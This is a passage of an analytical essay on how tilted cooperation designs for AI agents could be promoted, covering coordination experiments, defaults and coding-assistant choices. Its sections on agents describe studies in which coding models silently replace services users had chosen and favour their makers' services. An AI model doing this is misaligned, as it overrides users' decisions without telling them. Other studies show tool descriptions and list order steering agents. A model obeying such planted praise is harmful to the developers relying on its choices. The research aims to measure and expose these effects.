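The economist Roger Myerson, in *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, gives an example of how little it can take to make one choice the expected one. Strangers wearing name tags sit in a circle, and each writes down one player's name without consulting the others. If all the names match, the named player gets $200 and everyone else gets $100. Otherwise nobody gets anything. Just before they write, somebody walks in and puts a shiny crown on one player's head. The crown doesn't change the payoffs, but all the players can see it and know that the others can too, so each has a reason to write the wearer's name.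 Myerson's visitor has no stake in the result, but a visitor who had agreed to share the wearer's extra $100 could have done the same thing.

The crown's effect depends on what the players already believe about crowns. Myerson points out that where leaders have traditionally carried a special staff, the players might name whoever held the staff, even if somebody else wore a crown. The effect also depends on the rules of the game. If players instead got $100 each time anyone wrote their name, they would all write their own names, whoever wore the crown. A mark can determine which of several equilibria people choose, but it cannot make them do something that would be against their interests even if everyone else did it.

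The person who selects the equilibrium can profit from doing so. Suppose two players want a prize worth $20, and each must either claim it or leave. A lone claimant gets the $20, but if both claim, each loses $1. In one equilibrium, player 1 claims and player 2 leaves. In another, the roles are reversed. In a third, each claims with probability 20/21, and both earn zero on average.

An arbitrator can improve on this without any power of enforcement. If the arbitrator announces that player 1 should claim, and player 2 believes that player 1 will, player 2 does better by leaving (0) than by fighting (−1). A fair arbitrator could toss a coin, which would be worth $10 on average to each player. But player 1 would pay up to $20 for a favourable announcement, and player 2 could still do no better than obey it. Myerson, in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009), remarks that the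 arbitrator may profit from this power. In lecture notes on that article, Myerson adds that a leader can use the income from holding such a position to reward the supporters who helped the leader gain it. Similarly, a promoter whose recommendations developers usually follow can benefit itself by recommending a design that favours its own agents.

The arbitrator's power lasts only as long as people agree about who has the last word, because the losing player would like to ask somebody else. People can also choose to recognise an arbitrator only while he behaves well. Myerson notes that if everyone could observe a leader perfectly, there would be equilibria in which they immediately replaced one who served himself. When followers see only part of what the leader does, they may have to give something up to keep him honest. An openly self-serving design therefore puts its promoter's standing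 at greater risk than a hidden self-serving clause does, at least until somebody finds the clause.

Too much power can also hurt the person who holds it. In another of Myerson's models, one player decides how much to invest in an asset before a leader decides who owns it. The leader will always award it to himself, so the other player invests as little as possible and both lose. By analogy, if a promoter can rewrite a default after outsiders have built products on it, few outsiders may want to build on it, and the promoter might gain by giving up that power.

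### How sure the disadvantaged side must be

Schelling thought that people who need to coordinate have to accept whatever signal they get, because the need to agree overrides the conflict over terms. "Beggars cannot be choosers about the source of their signal", he wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict*, or about how attractive it is. This advice is reasonable for someone who is sure the other side will follow the signal, but less so as that confidence falls.

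Suppose that a promoted design pays 15 to an insider and 6 to an outsider, that a rival design pays 6 to the insider and 15 to the outsider, and that both get nothing if they choose different designs. Let p be the probability, in the outsider's opinion, that the insider will use the promoted design. The outsider earns 6p on average by following and 15(1 − p) by holding out for the rival. Following is at least as good if

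6p ≥ 15(1 − p), which means p ≥ 15/21, or about 71 per cent.

If q is the probability the insider assigns to the outsider following, the insider expects to get 15q from choosing the promoted design and 6(1 − q) from choosing the rival. It should therefore choose the promoted design if q is at least 6/21, or about 29 per cent, so it can do so even when it thinks the outsider will probably refuse. The outsider must be fairly confident that the insider will choose the promoted design before following.

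The rival design has the same thresholds with the two sides swapped, so nobody can tell from the payoffs alone which design to expect. Something else has to break the tie, and someone promoting one of the designs can try to supply it.

For any pair of mirror-image designs, the disadvantaged side's threshold is the larger payoff divided by the sum of the two. It is 52 per cent for payoffs of 11 and 10, 62 per cent for 13 and 8, and 95 per cent for 20 and 1. If people reasoned in this way, a promoter would have to choose between a larger advantage in each encounter and wider adoption. If the rival design instead gave each side 10.5, the outsider would need to be 64 per cent sure that the insider would follow the 15/6 design, and the insider would need to be 41 per cent sure that the outsider would follow it.

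### Experiments with marked options

People do not respond to unequal payoffs quite as this arithmetic suggests. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) found that conspicuous labels work well when both players earn the same, but lose much of their effect when the payoffs differ even slightly. In one version, participants imagined that they and a University of Chicago student were each choosing between two Chicago skyscrapers, the Sears Tower and the less famous AT&T Building. With payoffs of $100 and $101 instead of $100 each, the disadvantaged player needs to be only 50.2 per cent sure of the other's choice, so the extra dollar should hardly matter.

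Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022), in *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, suggest that the conflict draws players' attention away from the label. Each player starts to wonder whether the other will go for the larger payoff, or will expect them to do so, and the choice the label suggests seems less obvious. Starting from Schelling's remark about beggars, the researchers asked whether a more conspicuous label would help players coordinate.

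Their subjects, students at the University of East Anglia, saw a pie with one red slice and at least one white slice. Two players earned the amounts printed on a slice if they both chose it, and nothing otherwise. In the games with opposed interests, one white slice reversed the payoffs of the red one, and any further white slices had the same payoffs as red. These extra slices made the red slice look more unusual without adding any new payoffs.

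In the main experiment, 210 participants each saw pies of only one size, with two, three, seven or eleven slices. Each made 40 choices over ten sets of payoffs and learned no results until the end, when the computer picked one choice to pay out. The table compares the smallest and largest pies in the games where the two main options were equally good overall. The second column gives the expectation that the disadvantaged player needs when there are two slices. Expected coordination is the probability that a randomly chosen pair pick the same slice.

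| Payoffs on the red slice | Expectation needed | Chose red, 2 slices | Chose red, 11 slices | Expected coordination, 2 slices | Expected coordination, 11 slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 50% | 70% | 92% | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| 10.1 and 10 | 50.2% | 54% | 77% | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 11 and 10 | 52% | 53% | 72% | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 13 and 8 | 62% | 55% | 72% | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| 15 and 6 | 71% | 54% | 72% | 0.49 | 0.57 |

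Salience clearly helped, even in the most uneven of these games, where the share choosing red rose from 54 to 72 per cent. It also changed what a disadvantaged player ought to do. Suppose that such a player faced opponents who chose as the whole group did. With two slices, choosing red would have earned 6 × 0.54 = 3.2 on average, and choosing white 15 × 0.46 = 6.9. With eleven slices, only 25 per cent chose the white slice with the reversed payoffs, so choosing red would have earned 4.3 and choosing that slice 3.8. Following the label had been a costly mistake, and more salience made it the slightly better choice. (The published shares combine favoured and disadvantaged players, so this is only approximate.)

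Increasing the tilt beyond the smallest difference had almost no effect. With eleven slices, 72 per cent chose red whether it paid 11 and 10 or 15 and 6, although the threshold is much higher in the second case. If developers behaved the same way, a promoter whose default was already openly uneven would lose few adopters by making it more uneven. I expect companies to be less indifferent than these students, who did not see what the tilt cost them until the experiment was over.

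Everyone in the experiment could see both players' payoffs on every slice. Developers who don't know that a default contains a hidden clause favouring the promoter's agents will think they are playing something like the equal-payoff game, where 92 per cent chose red in the largest pie, rather than the 15/6 game, where 72 per cent did. Concealing the bias should therefore make the default easier to promote, as well as harder to object to.

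Larger stakes may not make people more willing to accept a focal point that favours one side. Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, found that higher stakes led more people to coordinate on the conspicuous option when the payoffs were equal, but not when they were unequal. This counts against the idea that companies would accept an openly tilted default simply because they have more to lose than student participants do. Emphasising what both sides stand to gain may work better. Rojo Arjona and colleagues report that Penczynski, Sitzia and Zheng improved coordination by making the players' common interest highly salient, although conflict still reduced coordination.

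It is not clear why a more conspicuous label works better. Economists usually explain behaviour in these games with two theories, and neither predicts the effect. In level-k models, people respond to what they imagine a naive player would do, and naive players look at their own payoffs first and use labels only to break ties. In team reasoning, people look for the rule that would serve the pair best if both followed it, and "choose red" is already the best available rule in a small pie. Rojo Arjona and colleagues think that salience makes people more likely to notice that a label could solve their problem.

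In another experiment, 98 participants saw all four sizes of pie. The number of slices had no significant overall effect, but this isn't clearly a failed replication, because participants chose red more often than in the main experiment, even in small pies. In the two-slice pie with equal payoffs, 96 per cent chose red, compared with 70 per cent in the main experiment. In the 15/6 game, however, red choices still rose with the number of slices, from 66 to 82 per cent.

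Rojo Arjona and colleagues suggest that people who had learned to choose the red slice in a large pie, where it was hard to miss, kept choosing it in smaller pies. Seeing pies of different sizes may also have drawn attention to the slice that never changed. The experiment did not test either explanation, but red choices in the two smaller pies rose faster over time than in the main experiment, as one would expect if people were learning. A promoter might exploit the same habit by first establishing a design where it is the obvious choice and nobody loses by it, then relying on developers to reuse it where the terms matter more.

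### Promoting a worse option

In one of the games, a white slice paid each player 11 and the red slice paid each player 10. With two slices, only 4 per cent chose red and expected coordination was 0.93. With eleven slices, 27 per cent chose red and expected coordination fell to 0.59. The conspicuous label interfered with a good rule the players already had, which was to choose the slice that paid most.

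On these figures, a player's expected earnings fell from about 10.2 to about 6.6. Nearly all of that loss came from mismatches, because the label persuaded only some players to choose red. If it had persuaded everyone, each player would have earned 10, even though red was the worse option.

The same thing happened when the red slice paid 12 and 9 and the alternative paid 10 and 11, much like a choice between a tilted default and a more even rival. The share choosing red rose from 35 to 51 per cent, but expected coordination fell from 0.54 to 0.46. A promoter that wins half the market this way may harm outsiders more than one that wins all of it, and its own agents also lose whenever they meet someone who chose the rival.

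Making an option more salient did not always make people more likely to choose it. When red paid the two players 18 and 12 and the alternative paid them 10 and 11, red was better for both, yet the share choosing it fell from 85 per cent with two slices to 72 per cent with eleven. Rojo Arjona and colleagues could only speculate about the reason. They found a reliable benefit from salience where the two options were mirror images, and mixed results where one was more efficient or more equal. Real designs will usually differ in both efficiency and equality.

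### Training people to expect a division

A promoter could also try to create expectations through experience. Binmore and colleagues tested whether this works, and how long the effect lasts, in their bargaining experiment. Groups of twelve students first played ten practice games against robots programmed to move their demands gradually towards one of four solutions (equal-increments, Kalai–Smorodinsky, Nash or utilitarian). A screen showed each student the latest demands of all potential partners. The students then played 40 games against each other for real prizes.

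Practice games were enough to start groups near whichever of the four solutions they were trained on, even though the students knew their practice partners were robots. Their later play depended on the solution. The table gives the distance, in lottery tickets, between each solution and the median demands of the groups trained on it.

| Solution used in training | Distance in the first two real games | Distance in the last two real games |
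|---|---|---|
| Equal increments | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Nash | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Utilitarian | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The equal-increments and utilitarian solutions did not last. Because the limit on joint demands was slightly uncertain, neither was an exact equilibrium, and players could gain a little by changing their demands. A ticket was worth about ten cents, and in the first real games the median players could have gained between 0.2 and 0.7 of a ticket this way. By the end, the possible gain had fallen to less than 0.05 of a ticket. Binmore and colleagues had not expected students to care about such small amounts. Five further groups, who were not shown how much each demand would earn on average, also moved away from equal increments.

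The training still affected where people ended up. Because demands moved in steps of a tenth of a ticket, the game had twelve exact equilibria with compatible demands, ranging from 6.3 tickets for player I and 3.6 for player II to 9.3 and 2.5. The groups trained on the equal-increments division had moved 2.6 tickets away from it by the end. The Nash solution is about 4.5 tickets away from that division, so these groups seem to have stopped near the first equilibria they reached. The groups trained on the Nash solution stayed there. A promoter may therefore be able to influence which equilibrium people settle on, and the range here was wide enough to make that worthwhile.

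Afterwards the students said what they thought each player ought to get. Each group's median answer closely followed its median final demand, and across groups an extra ticket in player I's final demand went with almost exactly one extra ticket in the amount called fair. The relationship was much weaker among individuals, whose final demands explained only about 14 per cent of the variation in their answers. The experimenters asked only after play had ended, so views about fairness may have guided the demands rather than followed them. But if the students had arrived with firm views, ten games against robots would probably not have moved their starting points so easily. Users of a tilted default may likewise come to see its terms as fair because they are used to them, which would make complaints less likely.

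These results agree with Myerson's point about the crown. Manufactured salience can get people to start with almost any arrangement, but the arrangement lasts best when nobody gains by leaving it. An openly uneven equilibrium should therefore outlast a hidden clause, which users gain by deleting once they know about it. Seeing everybody's demands helped the students in Michigan find something better. Developers who see only their own agents' results would have much less information.

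### What stands out to language models

Unlike students in a laboratory, developers can talk to each other, test several designs and take months to decide. They may also let language models choose, either as coding assistants or as agents that select their own protocols, and then it matters which designs are salient to the models.

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models the questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question offered a short list of options, and the models had to pick one, guess a partner's choice, or try to match a partner's choice. The score is the probability that two randomly chosen answers match, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice scores about 1, and complete agreement scores 5 when there are five options.

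When asked to coordinate, people scored 1.85 in Amsterdam and 2.18 in Nottingham. Llama models from Meta scored 2.24 and 2.50, and Qwen models from Alibaba scored 1.92 and 2.14. Models from the same family matched each other more often than models from different families. In a mixed group, the models remained competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

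The models often relied on different cues than people did. Most people trying to match a partner's choice among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario chose Florida, but the models nearly always chose whichever option was listed first. More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, often produced a longer, more elaborate argument and then chose the first option anyway.

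Aharon and colleagues shuffled the lists, so picking the first option was a poor way to coordinate. Outside the laboratory, many agents may consult the same documentation or registry and see the options in the same order. Picking the first would then work very well, and whoever had ordered the list would have chosen the design. No experiment here has tested this directly, but ordering the list would be an easy way to make a design salient, and much harder for people to notice than a crown.

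Instructions can also change what stands out. When the prompt recommended an option entirely different from the others, the models almost always chose Ontario, the only option outside the United States. They scored 4.96 out of 5 when simply picking, but only 2.86 when asked to coordinate. When another prompt told the models to think about what a person from Nottingham would choose, nearly all of them chose Saturday night in a question about times of the week. Aharon and colleagues warn that somebody could use such steering to "manipulate or homogenise choices".

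These questions involved no conflict of interest, but Aharon and colleagues also used a game that did. In the Bargaining Table, two players see discs of different values on a board, and each separately decides which of them should get each disc. If they agree on a disc, the chosen player gets its value. If they disagree, both lose a fifth of its value. Aharon and colleagues paired the models' choices with recorded human choices. GPT-oss-120B behaved much like a program that gives each disc to the nearer player. It averaged 28.5 points, while the people averaged 32.0. When the prompt told it to maximise its own payoff, its average fell to 27.3.

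This suggests that a capable model may accept an obvious division even when the other side gets more. The smaller GPT-oss-20B earned about as much as the larger model, but its partners averaged only 18.8 points, far fewer than the larger model's partners. But this game is less like a single default that favors one side than the 15/6 game is. Position on the board is a neutral cue that nobody had arranged for their own benefit, and there were many discs to divide, so each side could expect to receive something.

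There is little evidence from games closer to that one. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) cites earlier research which found that language models perform poorly in the Battle of the Sexes, where both players want to match but prefer different outcomes. It also cites work which found that agents with similar training can converge on correlated strategies. These findings leave open whether agents would reject a default that favors one party or all accept it for the same reason.

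*Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) uses a game in which one outcome gives the two agents payoffs of 10 and 7 and the other gives them 7 and 10. It treats consistent agreement on one agent's preferred outcome as a possible sign of dominance or bias. For the disadvantaged agent to gain by accepting that outcome, it needs to be at least 59 per cent sure that the other agent will choose it too. To test engineered salience, an experimenter could list one outcome first or describe it as the usual choice, vary how much it favours one side, and count how often agents on the other side accept it. The test would also need to include current models, since the main results of Aharon and colleagues come from open-weight models released in 2024 and 2025.

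## How do publications, software tools and defaults spread one design?

An experimenter can make an option stand out to everyone in a laboratory at once, but a cooperation program usually becomes the obvious choice more slowly, as people write about it, turn it into working code, include it in other software and build on it. A promoter can influence each of these steps, some of them with little effort.

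The purchasing agents described earlier can save 100 by ordering together if they agree on how to divide the saving. A large retailer might want all such agents to divide savings in proportion to order size, because its orders are nearly always larger.

### From a paper to a package

The retailer can begin with a paper that names the design, so that developers can search for it and ask each other whether they support it. The retailer can choose a flattering name, such as "fair-share ordering", and flattering test cases. With orders of 55 and 45, the smaller buyer gets 5 less than it would from an equal split. With orders of 90 and 10, it gets 40 less. A paper that reported only cases like the first would be accurate but would still mislead small buyers. Producing the paper would take a few months of researchers' time, and reviewers might criticize it.

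The next step is a reference implementation, a working program that other developers copy or compare with their own. Its code must specify details that a paper can leave open, such as how long to search for a proof, whether order size means money or units, and what each buyer would have paid alone. Developers who copy the code usually copy these values too, with good reason, because small differences can make cooperative programs defect, as a PrudentBot threshold of 0.95 instead of 0.9 did. The retailer would need a few engineers to write the program and would have to maintain it for years, since developers tend to avoid abandoned code. Publishing the program also gives readers a chance to find any hidden clause in it.

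Many developers will first see the design in a package or template, such as the sample project included with a framework for building agents. The retailer can offer the framework's maintainers a finished integration, sponsor their work or pay for placement. The maintainers may refuse, particularly if they work for a competitor. If they accept, developers who have never read the paper will start with the proportional split already in their code.

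Today's agent protocols spread in much the same way. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI applications to find and use outside tools. It also supplied development kits, ready-made connectors for services such as GitHub and Slack, and support in its own desktop application, so developers could try the protocol without implementing a specification. OpenAI, a competitor, added MCP to its agent toolkit in March 2025. In April 2025, Google announced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents describe their skills and pass tasks to each other, with sample code and a list of more than 50 partner companies.

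Neither protocol is a cooperation program in the game-theoretic sense. An agent that uses A2A can learn what another agent claims it can do without seeing that agent's code, and the protocol does not specify whether to cooperate or how to divide a gain. A cooperation program could still spread through the same development kits. If the sample purchasing agent in a popular kit used the proportional split, developers who only wanted the messaging would get the split as well, so it matters who governs the kit.

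### What being the default is worth

Some developers will keep the proportional split because it is already there. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies of preselected options, with 73,675 participants. Preselecting an option increased its uptake by an average of 0.68 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). According to Columbia Business School, where three of the four researchers worked, people choosing between two options pick the preselected one 27 per cent more often on average. The effect varied a lot between studies and was stronger when people took the default as a recommendation, so a promoter has reason to get a trusted body to set the default.

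*The Limits of Defaults* (2021) cites two well-known examples of the effect of defaults. When an employer enrolled new staff in a retirement plan automatically, 86 per cent took part, compared with 50 per cent when they had to sign up. In another study, 82 per cent agreed to donate their organs when that was the default and 42 per cent when it was not. Recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects.

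In the donation study, 79 per cent of people who had to choose without a default agreed to donate. Making donation the default, which matched what most people wanted, raised agreement by only 3 percentage points, while making non-donation the default lowered it by 37. If developers behave similarly, a default will matter most when it differs from what they would have chosen themselves, as a promoter's tilted design does. Companies with money at stake may examine a default more carefully than people filling in a form, but unlike organ donors, they also have a reason to keep it, because they need to match what others choose.

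A supplier may be willing to spend heavily to be the default. Nylen reports in *Google to appeal U.S. court ruling of illegal monopoly in search* that Google paid more than $20 billion a year to be the default search engine on devices from Apple, Samsung and others. It paid this much even though iPhone users can pick another search engine in their browser settings. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally monopolised search through these contracts, and Nylen reports his finding that they kept rivals out of key distribution channels.

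After a second trial in 2025, Mehta allowed Google to keep paying for default placement but required it to rebid the deals every year. According to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling* (2026), he also barred exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share search data with competitors. These remedies took effect in February 2026, but by late May Google did not yet have to share any data because the details were still unsettled.

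Both sides have appealed. Google argues that it won on quality, and that there is no finding that its customers would have chosen a rival without the contracts. The Justice Department and the states want the appeals court to consider banning the payments altogether (Perlman, 2026, *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban*). Without a ban, the states say in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". The court had not ruled by early October 2026, and both sides had asked it to hear the case as soon as December 9. Google was still arguing then that competition on the merits is always lawful (MediaPost, 2026, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*).

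The payments show that Google valued default placement highly, but not how many users it would have lost without it. A company might also pay mainly to keep a rival from getting the position. Placement would presumably be far cheaper for a cooperation program, especially in a new framework whose maintainers need money and do not yet know how many people will use it. A case from cryptography suggests that promoters can also buy placement for a design with a backdoor.

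### What coding assistants choose

Developers increasingly let a language model write their code, and the model chooses many of the components. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 525 Python tasks that did not name a code library. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries. The models used pandas, an established data library, in 58 per cent of tasks and never used Polars, a newer alternative whose popularity was growing twice as fast. When asked to start a web server project, they used the older Flask in 88 per cent of responses and FastAPI in 9 per cent.

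Twist and colleagues also asked the models which programming language was best for various new projects. In 83 per cent of cases, the top recommendation was not the language the model used most. A developer who asks an assistant to compare cooperation designs and then tells it to build the one it recommends might therefore get a different design.

Models also favour particular companies. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, tested seven models on 17,014 prompts covering 30 kinds of application. For speech recognition, more than 78 per cent of the programs used Google's services. Market share did not fully explain these preferences. Microsoft had 23 per cent of the cloud market but appeared in only 2 per cent of the programs that needed cloud hosting, while Amazon's share of the programs was close to its 32 per cent market share.

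In 11,582 of 571,057 responses, or 2 per cent, the models replaced a service that the user had already chosen, most often when the user had asked for debugging or a translation into another programming language. In a small study with people, 87 per cent of participants did not notice the change. An assistant fixing an unrelated bug could presumably replace a clean fair bot with a familiar default in the same way. Explicitly telling the models to keep the original service reduced replacements by about 20 percentage points on a set of prompts that included many known to trigger them. Asking the models to be fair and objective did not help.

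In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) examined whether models prefer services from the company that made them. They chose 20 programming tasks for which several companies offer comparable services. For each model, they measured how often it chose its own company's services and subtracted how often three models from unaffiliated companies chose those services. The models wrote either single pieces of code or, as agents, whole projects of ten files. The table gives the three largest differences, in percentage points.

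| Model | Company | Single pieces of code | Whole projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI, counted together with Microsoft | +7.9 | +18.2 |

Six of the ten affiliated models had a statistically significant preference for their own company's services when writing single pieces of code, and all seven that also worked as agents favoured those services in whole projects. Showing the models a list of alternatives reduced Nova Pro's preference in whole projects from 51.0 to 10.6 points but increased Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 13.1 to 19.6.

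Models also tended to stay with the company they chose first. When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose a Google service in the first file, Google accounted for 90 per cent of the choices in four later files with unrelated tasks. That figure alone does not show that the first choice influenced the others, because Gemini might have picked Google's services anyway. The evidence is stronger for Qwen 3.6 Plus, which started with a service from its maker, Alibaba, in only 4.5 per cent of projects. When it did, Alibaba accounted for 78 per cent of the later choices.

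Catal and colleagues stress that their results measure behaviour and are not evidence of intent. The companies' own documentation may have been prominent in the training data. Even so, a promoter that also supplies a coding assistant may get this advantage for free, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was deliberate.

Newer models are a little less dependent on packages. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 requests that named no tools. Where the agent made an identifiable choice, it picked GitHub Actions 94 per cent of the time for automated testing and deployment, and Stripe 91 per cent of the time for payments. Their company, Amplifying, repeated the exercise with a later model in *What Fable Actually Chooses*. Both tools' shares rose to 100 per cent, but the model wrote its own code instead of using a product in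 21.4 per cent of choices, up from 11 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. Amplifying sells this kind of research to software vendors, and it used a model to classify the answers in the earlier study, so these figures need independent confirmation.

If an assistant writes a cooperation program itself, the promoter cannot supply a tilted prover or use an update channel. The program might still cooperate with other programs, since robust designs can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma without sharing code. But purchasing agents would need a common rule for dividing their savings, and the assistant would probably use the rule it had seen most often.

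An AI assistant's choice of library matters most when a project starts. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) examined 26,760 code changes that AI agents proposed to existing projects. The agents imported libraries in 29.5 per cent of these changes but added a new dependency in only 1.3 per cent. Someone promoting a design would therefore gain little from assistants in projects that already have a cooperation program, unless somebody asks for a replacement.

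### Influencing a model through text

A promoter who does not own a coding assistant can still publish text that models will read, and some of it may enter the training data of future models. *BiasBusters* (2025) tested the effect of such exposure by training a model further on data that mentioned one tool unusually often. The model chose that tool more often afterward, but the tool never became dominant, so exposure explains only part of models' preferences for particular tools.

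Published examples may also help a model use a design correctly. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) found that models write working code more often for mainstream languages and frameworks than for niche ones. So a developer who tries two designs with an assistant may prefer the one with more published examples because it worked the first time.

Tutorials and sample projects are cheap to produce, but a promoter has to wait for the next model, cannot know what its developer will filter out, and may find rivals' text in the same training data. Amplifying compared two Anthropic models whose training data ended at the same time. Given the same requests, they agreed 95 per cent of the time on whether to use an outside product but only 80 per cent on which tool. This suggests that published text leaves a good deal of room for other influences, although the models' training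 data may have differed in other ways.

Text that a model reads while choosing has a quicker and often much larger effect. Agents commonly choose tools from lists in which each supplier describes its own tool. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, offered models two identical tools and changed only the description of one. Adding a sentence that said the tool was the most effective function and should be used whenever possible made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use it more than seven times as often as the other. Combining several changes increased the ratio to more than eleven to one.

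Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, found similar effects in a partly preregistered study of two small OpenAI models. Praise with no checkable claims increased a tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points. When two tools had identical descriptions, the one listed first led by about 72 points. In a less controlled experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second position instead. These results support the idea that whoever orders a list can make a design salient to models, although they would need to know which models will read it.

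Praise also made some models overlook a tool's limits. When a tool's numerical limit was too low for the task, such as emailing 120 recipients, the smallest model chose it in 16 per cent of trials without praise and 51 per cent with praise. Neither model ever chose a tool that did not cover the right region or language, even when it was praised. By analogy, a model might miss a tilt stated as a percentage more easily than one stated as a rule about who may take part. Wang describes the results as provisional, and larger models may be harder to mislead.

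Changing a tool's description takes little effort, so rivals can do it too. Across ten models, Faghih and colleagues found that a tool with several changes to its description only slightly outperformed one with just the assertive sentence, by 38 to 37 per cent. A promoter is therefore likely to gain a lasting advantage from such changes only if competitors don't copy them, or if enough developers adopt the promoter's design before competitors catch up.

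### Tests, existing users and the cost of leaving

Once several companies have their own versions of a design, they need conformance tests, programs that check whether each version follows the standard. Whoever writes the tests can make optional details compulsory. If the retailer creates its tests by recording what its own reference implementation does, an agent that measures order size differently will fail, even if the paper allows that measure. The tests take engineering time to write and have little influence until marketplaces or large buyers require agents to pass them.

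Existing users then become a reason for others to join. Economists call this a network effect. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro, and Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner, developed much of the theory in the mid-1980s. Suppose that design A is worth 10 to a newcomer plus 1 for each existing user, and design B is worth 12 plus 1 for each of its users. B is the better design, but if A has a users and B has b, a newcomer chooses A when

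10 + a > 12 + b, which means a − b > 2.

Once the inferior design leads by more than two users, every newcomer therefore chooses it, which increases the lead. A promoter could buy the initial lead. The table shows what it would have to pay if nobody used either design yet.

| Existing users of A | Value of A | Value of B | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 | just over 2 |
| 1 | 11 | 12 | just over 1 |
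| 2 | 12 | 12 | just over 0 |
| 3 | 13 | 12 | none |

The promoter can pay the first three users slightly more than 3 in total to join, and everyone after them joins without payment. It could also use three of its own agents in their place. Katz and Shapiro showed in 1986 that a technology with an owner can beat a better one without an owner, because the owner can afford early losses that it expects to recover later. If B also had a promoter, the two promoters would have to bid against each other.

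Leaving a widely used design is harder than joining it. If twenty developers use A, each gets 10 plus 1 for each of the other nineteen, or 29. They would each get 31 if they all used B, but a developer who switched alone would get only 12. Switching would make developers better off only if at least nineteen of them switched together. Farrell and Saloner showed in 1985 that users who know each other's preferences and decide one after another will all move to a new standard that they all prefer. Users who are unsure of the others' preferences may each wait for someone else to switch first.

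The size of a design's lead also limits how large an open tilt can be. Suppose A and B are equally good, except that the promoter has added terms to A that reduce each outsider's payoff by t. Newcomers still choose A as long as t is smaller than its lead in users. With a lead of ten, the promoter could take almost 10 from each newcomer, so users who make no mistake may later accept a tilt that would have put off the first users.

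Newcomers also care about future users. If developers expect A to end up more than two users ahead of B, they will choose A before anybody has adopted either. Salience can therefore replace an actual lead. Announcing a long list of partners may be enough to create that expectation, even if few of them have written any code.

This all depends on A and B being incompatible. If users of A and B could cooperate, a newcomer would benefit from all of them whichever design it chose, so it would choose B, which is worth 2 more. A promoter with an inferior or openly tilted design therefore has a reason to prevent compatibility, and outsiders have a reason to pay for software that translates between designs.

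Network effects protect a hidden clause less well, because users who find it can delete it and still cooperate with all their partners. The promoter could discourage this with a conformance test that only unmodified copies pass, and could defend the test as a security measure. Users would then have to keep the clause or lose their certification.

### When promotion becomes engineered salience

Good designs spread through the same channels. Their developers also write papers, maintain code, publish examples and ask frameworks to include them, and few people would hear of these designs otherwise. Twist and colleagues point out that code is often more reliable and easier to combine with other people's code when models rely on familiar libraries.

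Ordinary promotion recommends a design to developers on its merits, such as its speed, its test results or how it divides gains. Engineered salience relies instead on a flattering name, first place in a list or a payment to make the design the default. The two overlap because wide use makes a design more useful to people who need partners, so a promoter who points this out is being both honest and self-serving. Engineered salience does harm when the design it promotes favors one party over others. If a retailer paid to put an equal split first in every list, small buyers would have little to complain about.

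Even a tilted default can be better than none. Suppose that two buyers with orders of 80 and 20 could save 100 every month. The proportional split gives the smaller buyer 20 a month, or 240 in a year. An equal split would give it 50 a month, but if developers needed m months to agree on one, it would get only 50(12 − m) in the first year. Assuming it could not switch later, waiting would pay over that year only if

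50(12 − m) > 240, which means m < 7.2.

If agreement would take eight months, the smaller buyer does better to accept the retailer's default straight away.

This argument supports having an early default, but it supports an early equal split just as well. But someone has to pay for the code, tests and maintenance, and the retailer is willing to do so partly because it expects to get more from the proportional split. A neutral body could choose more even terms, but only if it found the money and published its design before the retailer had a lead.

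## Have tilted technical standards been promoted and adopted before?

Even a neutral body can publish a tilted design. In June 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approved a random-number generator named Dual EC. Civilian government agencies must follow NIST's cryptographic standards, and companies around the world use them as a guide. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, had supplied the design and two constants in it. Whoever chose those constants could have kept a secret that makes the generator's output predictable.

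### Two constants and a secret relation

Computers need unpredictable numbers to make encryption keys. A pseudorandom generator keeps a small amount of true randomness as its secret internal state and uses it to compute as many numbers as the software needs. Anyone who learns the state can compute every later number. Encryption software sends some of these numbers in the open, for example to label a session, and uses others as secret keys, so the visible numbers must not reveal the state.

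Dual EC uses two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, here a set of points with a rule for adding them. Adding P to itself s times gives the point sP. This is easy to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to recover s from P and sP. The generator's state is a number s. It outputs most of one coordinate of sQ and uses one coordinate of sP as its next state.

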